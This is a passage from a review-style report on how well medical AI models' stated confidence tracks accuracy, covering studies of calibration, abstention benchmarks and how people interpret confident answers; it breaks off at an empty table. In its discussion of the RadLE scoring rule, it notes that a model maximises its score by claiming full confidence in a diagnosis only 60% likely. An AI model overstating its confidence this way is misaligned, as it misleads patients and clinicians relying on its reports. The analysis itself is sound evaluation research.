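Two papers appear to reach opposite conclusions about stated confidence. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative correlation between stated confidence and accuracy, −0.56 on Arabic exam questions and −0.50 on the same questions in English. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.876 for one small model deciding between dementia and depression.

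The Arabic result covers five open models, three general and two medically tuned. Abouzahir and colleagues take it to mean that a model's more confident answers are less accurate on average. But they do not state whether each data point is an answer, a group of answers or a whole model, and the meaning of the correlation depends on which it is.

If each point were a single answer, a correlation of −0.56 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.17, assuming that about half the answers are right and that confidence has a similar bell-shaped spread among right and wrong ones. The models would then be very good at detecting their errors but would usually state higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. That AUROC would be far below any for stated confidence in the other medical studies here, so the points are more likely to be averages.

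If each point is a model, the result applies only to the across-models claim, not to single answers. With five models, a correlation of −0.56 has a P value of about .33, and one of −0.50 has a P value of about .39. Chance could easily produce both correlations, and the results in the two languages don't independently confirm each other because they come from the same models and questions.

The prompt may also have made the confidence less informative. It required the confidence on the first line and the answer on the second, with no explanation. Kumaran and colleagues found signs that Gemma evaluates an answer while processing it, but here the models had to state their confidence before they had written an answer to process. The prompt also told them to avoid 100% unless absolutely certain. Abouzahir and colleagues ran the three largest local models with their parameters rounded to four bits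 to fit the hardware, which may have affected those models too.

Nazzal's test was much narrower. Nazzal gave GPT-4.1-nano 45 invented patient descriptions, each in three prompt formats, and asked whether the evidence favoured Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. Some descriptions contained strong evidence for one side, while others contained moderate or contradictory evidence or left out important information. The model gave its diagnosis before its confidence.

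The model answered 101 of 108 trials correctly (93.5%), leaving out the cases with no correct answer. Treating the trials as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.78 to 0.97. The true uncertainty is larger because the seven errors came from only three to five patients, some of whom the model got wrong in more than one prompt format.

All seven errors were in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline. The evidence conflicted in five of these cases, and information was missing in the other two. As in the anatomy and toxicology example, a model can therefore get a high pooled AUROC by being less confident on the harder kind of case. The 101 right and seven wrong answers make 707 pairs, and only 34 of those pairs (about 5%) compare answers from the same kind of case. The pooled AUROC of 0.876 therefore mostly shows that the model was less confident about harder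 cases.

That is still useful to a doctor, who doesn't know in advance which patients are hard for the model. There is also some evidence that confidence differs between right and wrong answers on similar cases. After adjusting for the strength of the evidence, missing or conflicting information, and the prompt format, Nazzal found that confidence was about five points higher on right answers.

The model handled missing information better than conflicting information. Missing information lowered its confidence by about five points, while conflicting information barely changed it. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression, the model's confidence averaged 73%, but it was right only 44% of the time. In all other cases, it was underconfident on average. Doctors could easily see patients with this conflicting evidence, since many older patients have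 symptoms of both conditions.

Nazzal ran the same test on four other models:

| Model | Accuracy | Approximate errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

GPT-5-nano's AUROC is the lowest and is based on the most errors. It is close to what Bentegeac and colleagues found for stated confidence in the GPT-4 models. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC can't be calculated. Researchers will need harder questions to measure whether more capable models state lower confidence when they are wrong.

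Abouzahir and colleagues and Nazzal therefore don't contradict each other. The Arabic result is probably a weak comparison of averages, on broad exam questions that the models often got wrong. The dementia result comes from one model, which made very few errors on a task designed to vary in difficulty. Neither result gives a figure that can be applied to an ordinary medical question.

Evidence from images also suggests that the task matters. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), a medical model classified images of bowel tissue, and its stated confidence had practically no connection with whether it was right. The AUROC was 0.4975, with a 95% interval from 0.494 to 0.501, which is too narrow for a shortage of cases to explain the result.

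### Medical tuning and the Spanish residency exam

If a model's confidence reflects its domain knowledge, changing what it knows about medicine should change its confidence. The closest thing to an experiment is to compare a medically tuned model with the general model it came from, because the two models share the same size and basic design.

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, compared Google's Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, which Google built from it. They tested both, along with two general models from the Qwen3 family, on 1,552 questions from eight years of the MIR, the exam that determines which specialty and hospital a new doctor in Spain can choose. The models answered without reasoning first. Confidence is the token probability of an answer option, rescaled so that the four options add up to 100%.

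| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC | Accuracy on the least confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8% | 99% | 0.80 | 38.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 94% | 0.80 | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 97% | 0.80 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 91% | 0.76 | 30.3% |

MedGemma was 2.3 points less accurate than Gemma and 4.7 points less confident. Because its confidence fell further than its accuracy, it was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE 0.026 lower. But its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as the difference in AUROC was only 0.002 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.028).

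The loss of accuracy is less certain than the unchanged AUROC. On the 2025 exam, which candidates sat after all four models had been released, MedGemma scored 77.8% and Gemma 76.8%. That exam had only 194 questions, too few to show which model has more medical knowledge. All four models did at least as well on it as on the earlier exams, which suggests that memorised questions were not inflating the scores.

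The four models ranked in the same order by mean confidence as by accuracy, whereas the correlation in the Arabic study was negative. The two orders would match by chance one time in 24, and they differ when only the 2025 exam is counted. Confidence also varied much less than accuracy did.

The MIR awards three points for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives none for a blank. Under the threshold rule, answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance *p* of being right is above 25%. A blind guess among four options neither gains nor loses points on average, so the exam may not be a good test of self-knowledge.

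Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues grouped each model's answers on the other seven exams by confidence and used the accuracy in each group as the estimate of *p*. They could not apply the 25% threshold directly to the models' probabilities because the largest of four probabilities that add up to 100% is always at least 25%, so the models would never have left a question blank.

Even with that correction, following the rule meant that every model would answer every question on all eight exams. The least confident tenth of Gemma's answers, about 155 in total, included about 60 right and 95 wrong. A wrong answer deducts a third of what a right one adds, so giving these answers raised Gemma's score by as much as about 28 extra right answers. If a wrong answer had deducted as much as a right one adds, they would have lowered its score by the equivalent of about 35 right answers, and Gemma would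 have done better to leave those questions blank.

Abstaining wasn't worthwhile because the penalty for a wrong answer was small. The models' confidence was still informative, since an AUROC of 0.80 means their probabilities could have identified many of the doubtful answers. A hospital might consider a wrong diagnosis many times worse than a request for a second opinion, and the same probabilities would be valuable under a penalty that large.

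A right answer can also rest on bad reasoning. In a separate part of the study, the models explained why they rejected each wrong option, and a larger model compared the explanations with physicians' commentary. Between 13% and 38% of the right answers came with at least one clinically unsound reason. Confidence was no lower on those answers than on the ones with sound reasons. The shares are probably too high, since the larger model sometimes misread explanations that contained a negative and no physician checked its grading. MedGemma gave unsound reasons about as often as Gemma did.

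### Other models trained on specialist text

Medical tuning doesn't always lower confidence. In the study by Omar and colleagues, Llama OpenBio was less accurate but more confident than the original model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) found a similar pattern in token probabilities when it compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a medically tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

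One task was to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The other task was to decide whether a word in a patient's notes was medical jargon that a layperson would not understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%. On both tasks, UltraMedical's highly confident answers were right less often than its confidence implied, and it was more overconfident than the general model.

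Most of the difference on the jargon task came from UltraMedical calling too many words jargon. In 368 cases it was wrong while the general model was right, and in 367 of them it labelled a supposedly ordinary word, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", as jargon.

These errors may be partly due to the answer key. All the words came from a set of terms that experts had marked as difficult for people with limited education. Keng and Sun then used a program to reclassify words as ordinary if their medical meaning was close to an everyday dictionary meaning. When UltraMedical labeled "vaccination" as jargon, its answer matched the experts' original label. The jargon task is therefore weaker evidence about medical knowledge and calibration than the definitions task.

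Keng and Sun also examined the components inside both models. Largely the same ones contributed most to the right definitions in each, so tuning had apparently not moved the knowledge. On the jargon task, UltraMedical gave too much weight to a few components that favoured the answer "jargon". Reducing their influence raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. This suggests that tuning can make a model more certain by strengthening a tendency it already had, without giving it better grounds for its answers. Keng and Sun caution that they compared two finished models and did not control the training, so they can't attribute every difference to the medical material.

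Specialist training doesn't always reduce accuracy. Abouzahir and colleagues found that the medically tuned Meditron 3 70B scored higher than the general Llama 3.3 70B, by about eight points in Arabic and one in English. The two models are related, but Meditron wasn't built from Llama 3.3, so this comparison is less direct than the one between Gemma and MedGemma.

In an older experiment, *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained versions of GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, almost entirely on 20 years of neuroscience papers. The model then had to identify the real abstract in each of 200 pairs, where the other abstract had an altered result.

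The models did this without answering in words. Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each abstract,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *t* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i*. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the difference between the two perplexities counted as its confidence.

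The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, was right 63% of the time when it also used a token vocabulary built from neuroscience text. Human neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Accuracy rose with confidence in all three model sizes, though the relationship was barely statistically significant in the smallest (P = .049).

This fits the argument from log loss, because these models were trained only to predict text and their confidence was computed directly from their probabilities. But Luo and colleagues did not make the same comparison for a GPT-2 trained on general text, which might have shown the same rise, so the result doesn't show that specialist training improved the models' self-knowledge. They also call the models calibrated because accuracy rose with confidence, which this report calls discrimination. Their confidence measure is a difference in perplexity, which can't be calibrated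 until it is converted into a probability of being right.

### Training the confidence itself

Medical tuning can change how much a model knows and how confident it is, but neither change has reliably made its confidence a better indicator of which answers are wrong. The only direct comparison of AUROC, between Gemma and MedGemma, found no difference.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state a confidence that matched how consistently it answered a question. The training aimed to improve the model's stated confidence, not its answers. Both calibration and discrimination improved, including on question sets from outside the training, one of which was medical.

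*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes training models on diagnosis and uncertainty together. The researchers used hospital records and tested whether models recognised when a diagnosis was uncertain. Before the training, the best model's accuracy at this was 5.7%, and the medically tuned models Med42-70B and BioLLaMA-70B did no better. Afterwards, accuracy ranged from 59% for BioLLaMA-70B to 66% for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model.

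## Recognising that a medical question cannot be answered

Most of the tests described so far gave the model a question with a right answer to find. Patients' questions don't always have one, and a model may do better to decline. The thiamine question can illustrate three situations that call for abstention:

- Lack of knowledge: the question is complete, but the model hasn't learned which vitamin the patient needs. A better model could answer it.
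- Missing option: the list offers vitamin C in place of thiamine. A model that knows the treatment can be certain that every option is wrong.
- Missing information: the question says only that a man is confused. Nobody could choose a vitamin from that, however much medicine they knew.

A model that handles one of these cases well may still fail at the others. To recognise that it lacks knowledge, a model has to estimate its own chance of being right. To recognise that the correct option is missing, it has to reject every option listed, which is harder than choosing one. For example, a model that rates thiamine, the correct answer, as somewhat more likely than B12 will get the original question right even if it is unsure about both. If thiamine is removed from the options, the model has to be fairly certain that B12 is wrong. When the question leaves out necessary information, the model has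 to identify which facts the answer depends on and recognise that they are absent.

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer should have low confidence in whatever it picks, but a model that chooses "none of the above" after ruling out every other option can reasonably state 100% confidence.

### MetaMedQA and its reanalysis

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne et al., 2025) tested 12 models on MetaMedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark that also records confidence and includes questions without a valid answer. Missing-answer recall is the share of questions with no correct option for which the model recognises that none is correct. Unknown recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model identifies as unanswerable. All 12 models did poorly, and they gave confident answers even when the correct option was absent.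 The paper concluded that models lack the metacognition, or ability to judge their own knowledge, that reliable medical reasoning requires.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on the benchmark's 1,373 questions and argues that metacognition is not a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
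| Mean stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing-answer recall | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unknown recall | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1-nano is the model that reached an AUROC of 0.876 in Nazzal's dementia test, so that figure clearly doesn't carry over to general medical questions. GPT-5.5 made no errors in Nazzal's test. It made enough errors here to test its stated confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, although its mean confidence on the wrong ones was still high.

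The results from these two models are weak evidence that the abilities are separate. GPT-5.5 did better on every measure, which would also be expected if there were only one ability. The better evidence is that GPT-4.1-nano was worse at noticing missing answers than at noticing unanswerable questions, while GPT-5.5 showed the reverse pattern. The claim that models lack essential metacognition now looks too sweeping. GPT-5.5 noticed about two thirds of the missing answers, and it can't have been rejecting every list of options, because its overall accuracy was 85%. However, it still missed 44% of the unanswerable questions.

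### When the right option is missing

The CLEAR study by Guo and colleagues examined missing options in much more detail. They took questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), the US licensing exam (MedQA) and the clinical challenges in the medical journal JAMA, which describe a complicated patient and ask what the reader would do next. They tested 15 open models on 1,200 questions from each source, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 400 from each. One version of each question included the right answer among the options, and another replaced it with "none of the above".

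On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o 30% of the time. All four Gemma 3 models chose it less often than the 25% that blind guessing would give. Adding more wrong options reduced abstention nearly twice as fast as it reduced accuracy on the ordinary version.

Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two scores the "humility deficit" and report that it grows with model size. The name is misleading because a model that answered at random would score 25% on both versions and have no deficit. Part of the growth therefore reflects larger models getting more of the ordinary questions right. GPT-5.2 had a large deficit, but it detected missing answers far more often than the Gemma models did. Any model with partial knowledge should also show some gap, since rejecting every option is the harder task.

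The wording of the abstention option had a large effect on how often models chose it. When Guo and colleagues replaced "none of the above" with "I don't know", GPT-5.2's abstention rate on the JAMA cases fell from just over 50% to 25%, and with "I need assistance" it fell to 20%. Most of the other models showed the same order of preference. The questions and the wrong options had not changed, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the fall. Guo and colleagues suspect that models avoid options that give them less authority. A more mundane explanation is that "I don't know" is the wrong reply when a model has identified the correct answer and found that it isn't listed.

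Another part of the study avoids that problem by offering both options at once. The models were told to choose "none of the above" if they could confidently rule out the other answers, and "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to make a diagnosis. The table shows the average over all 17 models, with three wrong options. Picking at random would give 20% for "none of the above", 20% for "I don't know" and 60% for the wrong options combined.

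| Questions | "None of the above" | "I don't know" | A wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 29% | 8% | 63% |
| MedQA | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| JAMA cases | 24% | 5% | 71% |

On the JAMA cases, the models were wrong more often than random guessing would have been, even though they had an option for uncertainty and were instructed to use it. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases.

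The study's detailed results are more mixed than its abstract, which says that adding an "I don't know" option increases wrong selections. The option raised GPT-5.2's rate of wrong selections by 3% on the JAMA cases and lowered it by 2% on MedQA. When the model reasoned in writing first, the option lowered the rate by 6% on the JAMA cases and raised it by 7% on MedQA. With 400 questions per set, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. The rates for four small models changed more, but also in opposite directions with and without written reasoning. It is safer to conclude that the extra option changes a model's other answers in ways that are hard to predict. Only four of the 17 models showed the desired response, switching some of their answers to "I don't know".

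CLEAR did not record confidence, so it can't show whether models were less confident when they picked a wrong option. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) recorded it in *When Confidence Fails*. They tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions, first with the right answer among the options and then with that answer replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

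| Model | Accuracy, answer present | Abstention, answer removed | Mean confidence, present → removed | Wrong with confidence above 80%, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 81% → 69% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 91% → 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 90% → 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 99% → 100% | 76.0% |

The fifth model, Llama 3 8B, abstained on 15.6% of questions. The table omits it because its published figures conflict. Its rate of confident errors (82.8%) is higher than its overall error rate (79.8%).

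GPT-5 had the worst abstention results of the four models in the table, below random guessing among four options, but the best results on stated confidence. Its mean confidence dropped by 12 points when the right answer was not among the options, and only about 23% of its wrong answers came with confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. So in many cases GPT-5's stated confidence seems to have reflected doubt about the answer it gave, which its choice of letter alone would not show.

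The wording may account for some of GPT-5's reluctance. The questions had lost only the right option, so a model that knew the answer could reasonably have judged "insufficient information" to be false. The wording doesn't explain why Mistral-7B stated nearly 100% confidence in a wrong answer. The probability it gave to the letter it chose was lower, averaging 66%. This might be a usable warning if the average is higher on ordinary questions, but the study doesn't report that figure.

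### When information is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried adding warnings to complete questions. The strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and asked the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. GPT-4o's mean confidence fell only from 91% to 90%, which the researchers count as a failure to incorporate uncertainty. But the warning was false, since no facts were missing, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% without it and 80% with it. Lower confidence would have shown that the model complied with the warning, not that it could better estimate its chance of being right.

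*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a fairer test because it removes key details from the questions. GPT-4.1-mini found and deleted these details in questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. Each question came in four versions, with the details kept or deleted and with or without an option to abstain.

They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible options instead of a single answer. The simpler of their two versions keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff. They used 30% of the questions to set the cutoff so that, on the rest, the set should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A set of one option means the model is fairly certain, and a larger set means it is less certain.

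Deleting the key details made the sets only slightly larger, while adding an option to abstain made them much larger. Machcha and colleagues take this as a reason to offer the option, which also led to more abstention. Some of the increase, though, might occur only because the option gives the set one more answer to include. The small effect of the deletions is more worrying, because a model whose confidence reflected an understanding of what a diagnosis depends on should have become much less certain.

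Human annotators then reviewed a sample of the questions with deleted details and judged that abstaining was appropriate for 77.55% of them. The annotators agreed with 71.43% of the models' abstentions (precision), but the models abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where the annotators thought they should (recall).

Machcha and colleagues infer from the precision that unnecessary abstention is rare, but a model that abstained at random would have a precision of about 78%, because most of these questions called for abstention. The percentages would also exactly match a very small sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention, with the model abstaining seven times, five of them appropriately. If the sample was that small, we can learn almost nothing from the precision, but we can still conclude that recall is low, since five out of 38 is clearly far too few.

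In CLEAR, written reasoning raised the rate of choosing "none of the above" by between 2.4 and 8.5 percentage points, depending on the questions, but in MedAbstain, turning on the thinking mode of Qwen models slightly lowered abstention. The two benchmarks tested different models, so this is only weak evidence that recognising a missing option and recognising missing facts are separate skills. This is plausible, since reasoning lets a model check each option in turn but also gives it an opportunity to reach a diagnosis that the facts don't support.

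An exam question often still allows a sensible guess after a few details are deleted, but a mammogram question doesn't if the mammogram is missing. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models that read images to assign a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast scan looks, with "none of the above" as an option. Some trials replaced the scan with a blank image or an unrelated photo, or omitted it.

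Without a valid image, InternVL and Qwen chose "none of the above" 75–100% of the time. Lingshu did so for the unrelated photo but not for a blank or absent image. The medically tuned MedGemma never did so for BI-RADS when given an invalid image. Lingshu's and MedGemma's answers are the clearest failures to recognise a limit, because partial knowledge could not justify a score for a scan that isn't there.

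Even when the models abstained correctly, their confidence was not always appropriate. With no image to read, Qwen's confidence in "none of the above" was near 100, as it should be, but InternVL's was about zero. This suggests that InternVL chose the option by default, without clearly recognising that the scan was missing.

### Leaving a case to a radiologist

Hard scans mainly test whether a model notices its own lack of knowledge, because the image is there and an expert could often read it. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) compared leading models with radiologists on such cases. The first version had 50 cases and scored only whether the diagnosis was right. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, GPT-5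 30%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which came out soon afterwards, 51%.

RadLE 2.0, from 2026, has 200 cases and also scores confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Under the threshold rule, a model should therefore answer only when it has a more than 50% chance of being right.

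The scoring gives a model a good incentive to abstain, but it discourages honest reports of moderate confidence if the lower confidence ratings work in the same way, with fewer points at stake. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and *w* points are at stake, its expected score is (2*p* − 1) × *w*. Whenever *p* is above 50%, this is highest at the largest *w*, so a model would do best by claiming full confidence in a diagnosis that is only 60% likely.

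Radiologists had a confidence-weighted score of 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, about what a model would get if it answered every case with full confidence and was right 69% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at passing uncertain cases to a specialist. Because a different model led on each measure, these results are further evidence that a model can be good at one of these abilities without being as good at the others.

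Several models would have scored much better by abstaining more often. Under the scoring rule, this means they were giving answers that were right less than half the time. The open models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. A badly worded option doesn't explain this, because "I don't know" is the right reply when a model can't read a scan.

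### Where the habit of answering comes from

Guo and colleagues blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they think makes models comply too readily with requests. They couldn't test this, because all 17 of their models were assistants and they had no base versions to compare them with. Human feedback is also unlikely to be the whole cause, since the largest base model that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022 already chose "none of the above" too rarely.

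Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that models learn to answer because nearly all the tasks in their training have a right answer. Ordinary exams would strengthen this habit. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) wrote textbooks and exam questions about an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, to separate reasoning from memorised facts. They warn that multiple-choice tests may reward test-taking tricks. Picking the most plausible option is a good strategy in an ordinary exam, but a model that does this when the right option is missing will fail, even if it has detected that none of the options fits.

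A researcher could tell this habit from ignorance by asking each question with and without its correct option, offering "none of the above" both times, and recording the model's confidence. If the model picks a wrong option but its confidence falls sharply when the correct one is missing, it has probably detected the problem and answered out of habit. Unchanged confidence would give no sign that it detected the problem. "None of the above" needs to appear both times because a model that always chose it would otherwise get a perfect abstention score. CLEAR and the study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues offered a way to abstain only when the correct answer was missing, so neither could measure how often a model would have rejected a list that contained it.

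## What a user may conclude from a confident answer

A confident answer is evidence that the answer is right only if the model is confident more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. In terms of odds, it is

P(right | confident) / P(wrong | confident) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(confident | right) / P(confident | wrong)]

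P(right) is the chance that the answer is right before the user considers the model's confidence. If the user knows only the question's field, P(right) is the model's domain knowledge. The last ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the confidence is as evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 70% of toxicology questions right and is highly confident on 85% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it is highly confident on 595 of the 700 it gets right and 225 of the 300 it gets wrong. A highly confident answer is therefore right about 73% of the time, so the user learns very little from the confidence. If the model were instead highly confident on 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, about 90% of its highly confident answers would be right.

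| Accuracy beforehand | Confident when right / when wrong | Chance of being right if confident | Chance of being right if not confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% / 75% | 73% | 58% |
| 70% | 80% / 20% | 90% | 37% |
| 40% | 80% / 20% | 73% | 14% |
| 95% | 85% / 75% | 96% | 92% |

A confident answer from a model that knows 40% of a field and has informative confidence has a 73% chance of being right, the same as one from a model that knows 70% and has nearly uninformative confidence. An unsure answer from a model that is right 95% of the time is more likely to be right than a confident answer from any of the other models.

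When confidence is recorded only as high or low, AUROC is the average of two shares, the right answers given with high confidence and the wrong answers given with low confidence. If a model is highly confident in 85% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, its AUROC is 0.55. If those figures are 80% and 20%, it is 0.80. The lower value is typical of the stated confidence of smaller models from 2023 and 2024 on medical exams. The higher value is close to the AUROC of token probability on the Spanish residency exam and of GPT-5.5's stated confidence on MetaMedQA.

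The rule also applies to a model's willingness to answer. When GPT-4o could abstain on short factual questions, it still gave 47% of the right answers it had given when forced to answer, and 37% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so choosing to answer raised the chance that it was right from 64% to 69%. If a model never abstains, the ratio is 1 and its willingness to answer is no evidence that it is right. An assured tone is no evidence either if the model uses it for every answer.

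### Judging an expert without the expertise

Patients have a similar problem with human experts, since they don't know enough cardiology to check a cardiologist's advice. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how laypeople should evaluate expert testimony and decide which rival expert to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between trying to settle the disputed issue and judging how reliable the experts are. Goldman and later writers took the second approach, because training gives experts such a large advantage on the issue itself.

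*Expertise and public policy*, a Parliament of Australia guide for policy makers, suggests five questions that a non-expert can ask. Do the arguments make sense? Which expert seems more credible? Which side do more experts support? Does anyone have a relevant interest or bias? What are the experts' track records?

The question about arguments doesn't help much with a chatbot, because a model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. Knowing that a company profits from its assistant is little help in judging whether a particular answer is right. Track records and numbers are more promising. Psychologists have also studied how people use confidence to judge whether a source is credible.

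*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how people judge witnesses. The British Psychological Society describes one in which people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, people found the less confident one more credible.

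MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this as an inference about calibration. Without other information, people assume that confidence is a valid sign of being right. Once they have seen how a witness's confidence relates to accuracy, they rely on that relationship instead.

It seems sensible to trust a confident witness less after learning that they were confidently wrong about something else, but chatbot users often can't judge a model this way. They would need to find out which of its earlier confident answers were wrong, and someone who asks about a symptom and then recovers may never learn whether the explanation was correct. Even when users do find an error, it may mislead them about the model's other answers. A witness who is overconfident about what they had for breakfast may well be overconfident about a car crash, but a model's calibration can differ a lot between tasks.

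### Physicians' own confidence

Physicians' confidence isn't a reliable guide either. In one experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones right, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. The more confident physicians also asked for fewer additional diagnostic tests, so overconfidence might stop a physician from finding a mistake.

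*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies and found little evidence that clinicians' confidence matches their diagnostic accuracy, whatever their experience. Only 33 of the studies analysed calibration, some reported underconfidence instead of overconfidence, and the reviewers did not assess the studies' quality. They did find signs that experienced clinicians are better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence. Among medical students, calibration improved with years of education but not with scores on tests of medical knowledge, so knowing more does not guarantee better-judged confidence in people either.

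The comparison shows that physicians can be poorly calibrated too, but not that a confident chatbot deserves as much trust as a confident physician. Patients usually have other reasons to trust a physician, such as a licence, supervised training and colleagues who see the results. A model's high score on a licensing exam replaces only some of these. The experiments also relied mostly on written cases, in which physicians couldn't examine the patient.

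### How people read a model's confidence

A model's confidence can help users only if the model's wording conveys it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The study measured the models' own confidence by token probability for MMLU and by P(True) for trivia.

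| Model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than readers of the explanations could. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so these models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The figures may differ on an ordinary mix of questions.

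In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the explanations were long, short or missing. People trusted the answers more when the wording was more certain, and also when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

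The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants had no knowledge of the subject, so they could doubt the model's answer without knowing the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

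Small changes in how an answer is introduced can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is too large for that.

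People who can look things up may benefit more from expressions of doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Some worked without AI. The others saw answers the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023, four right and four wrong. For some of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). The table shows estimated accuracy.

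| Group | All questions | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
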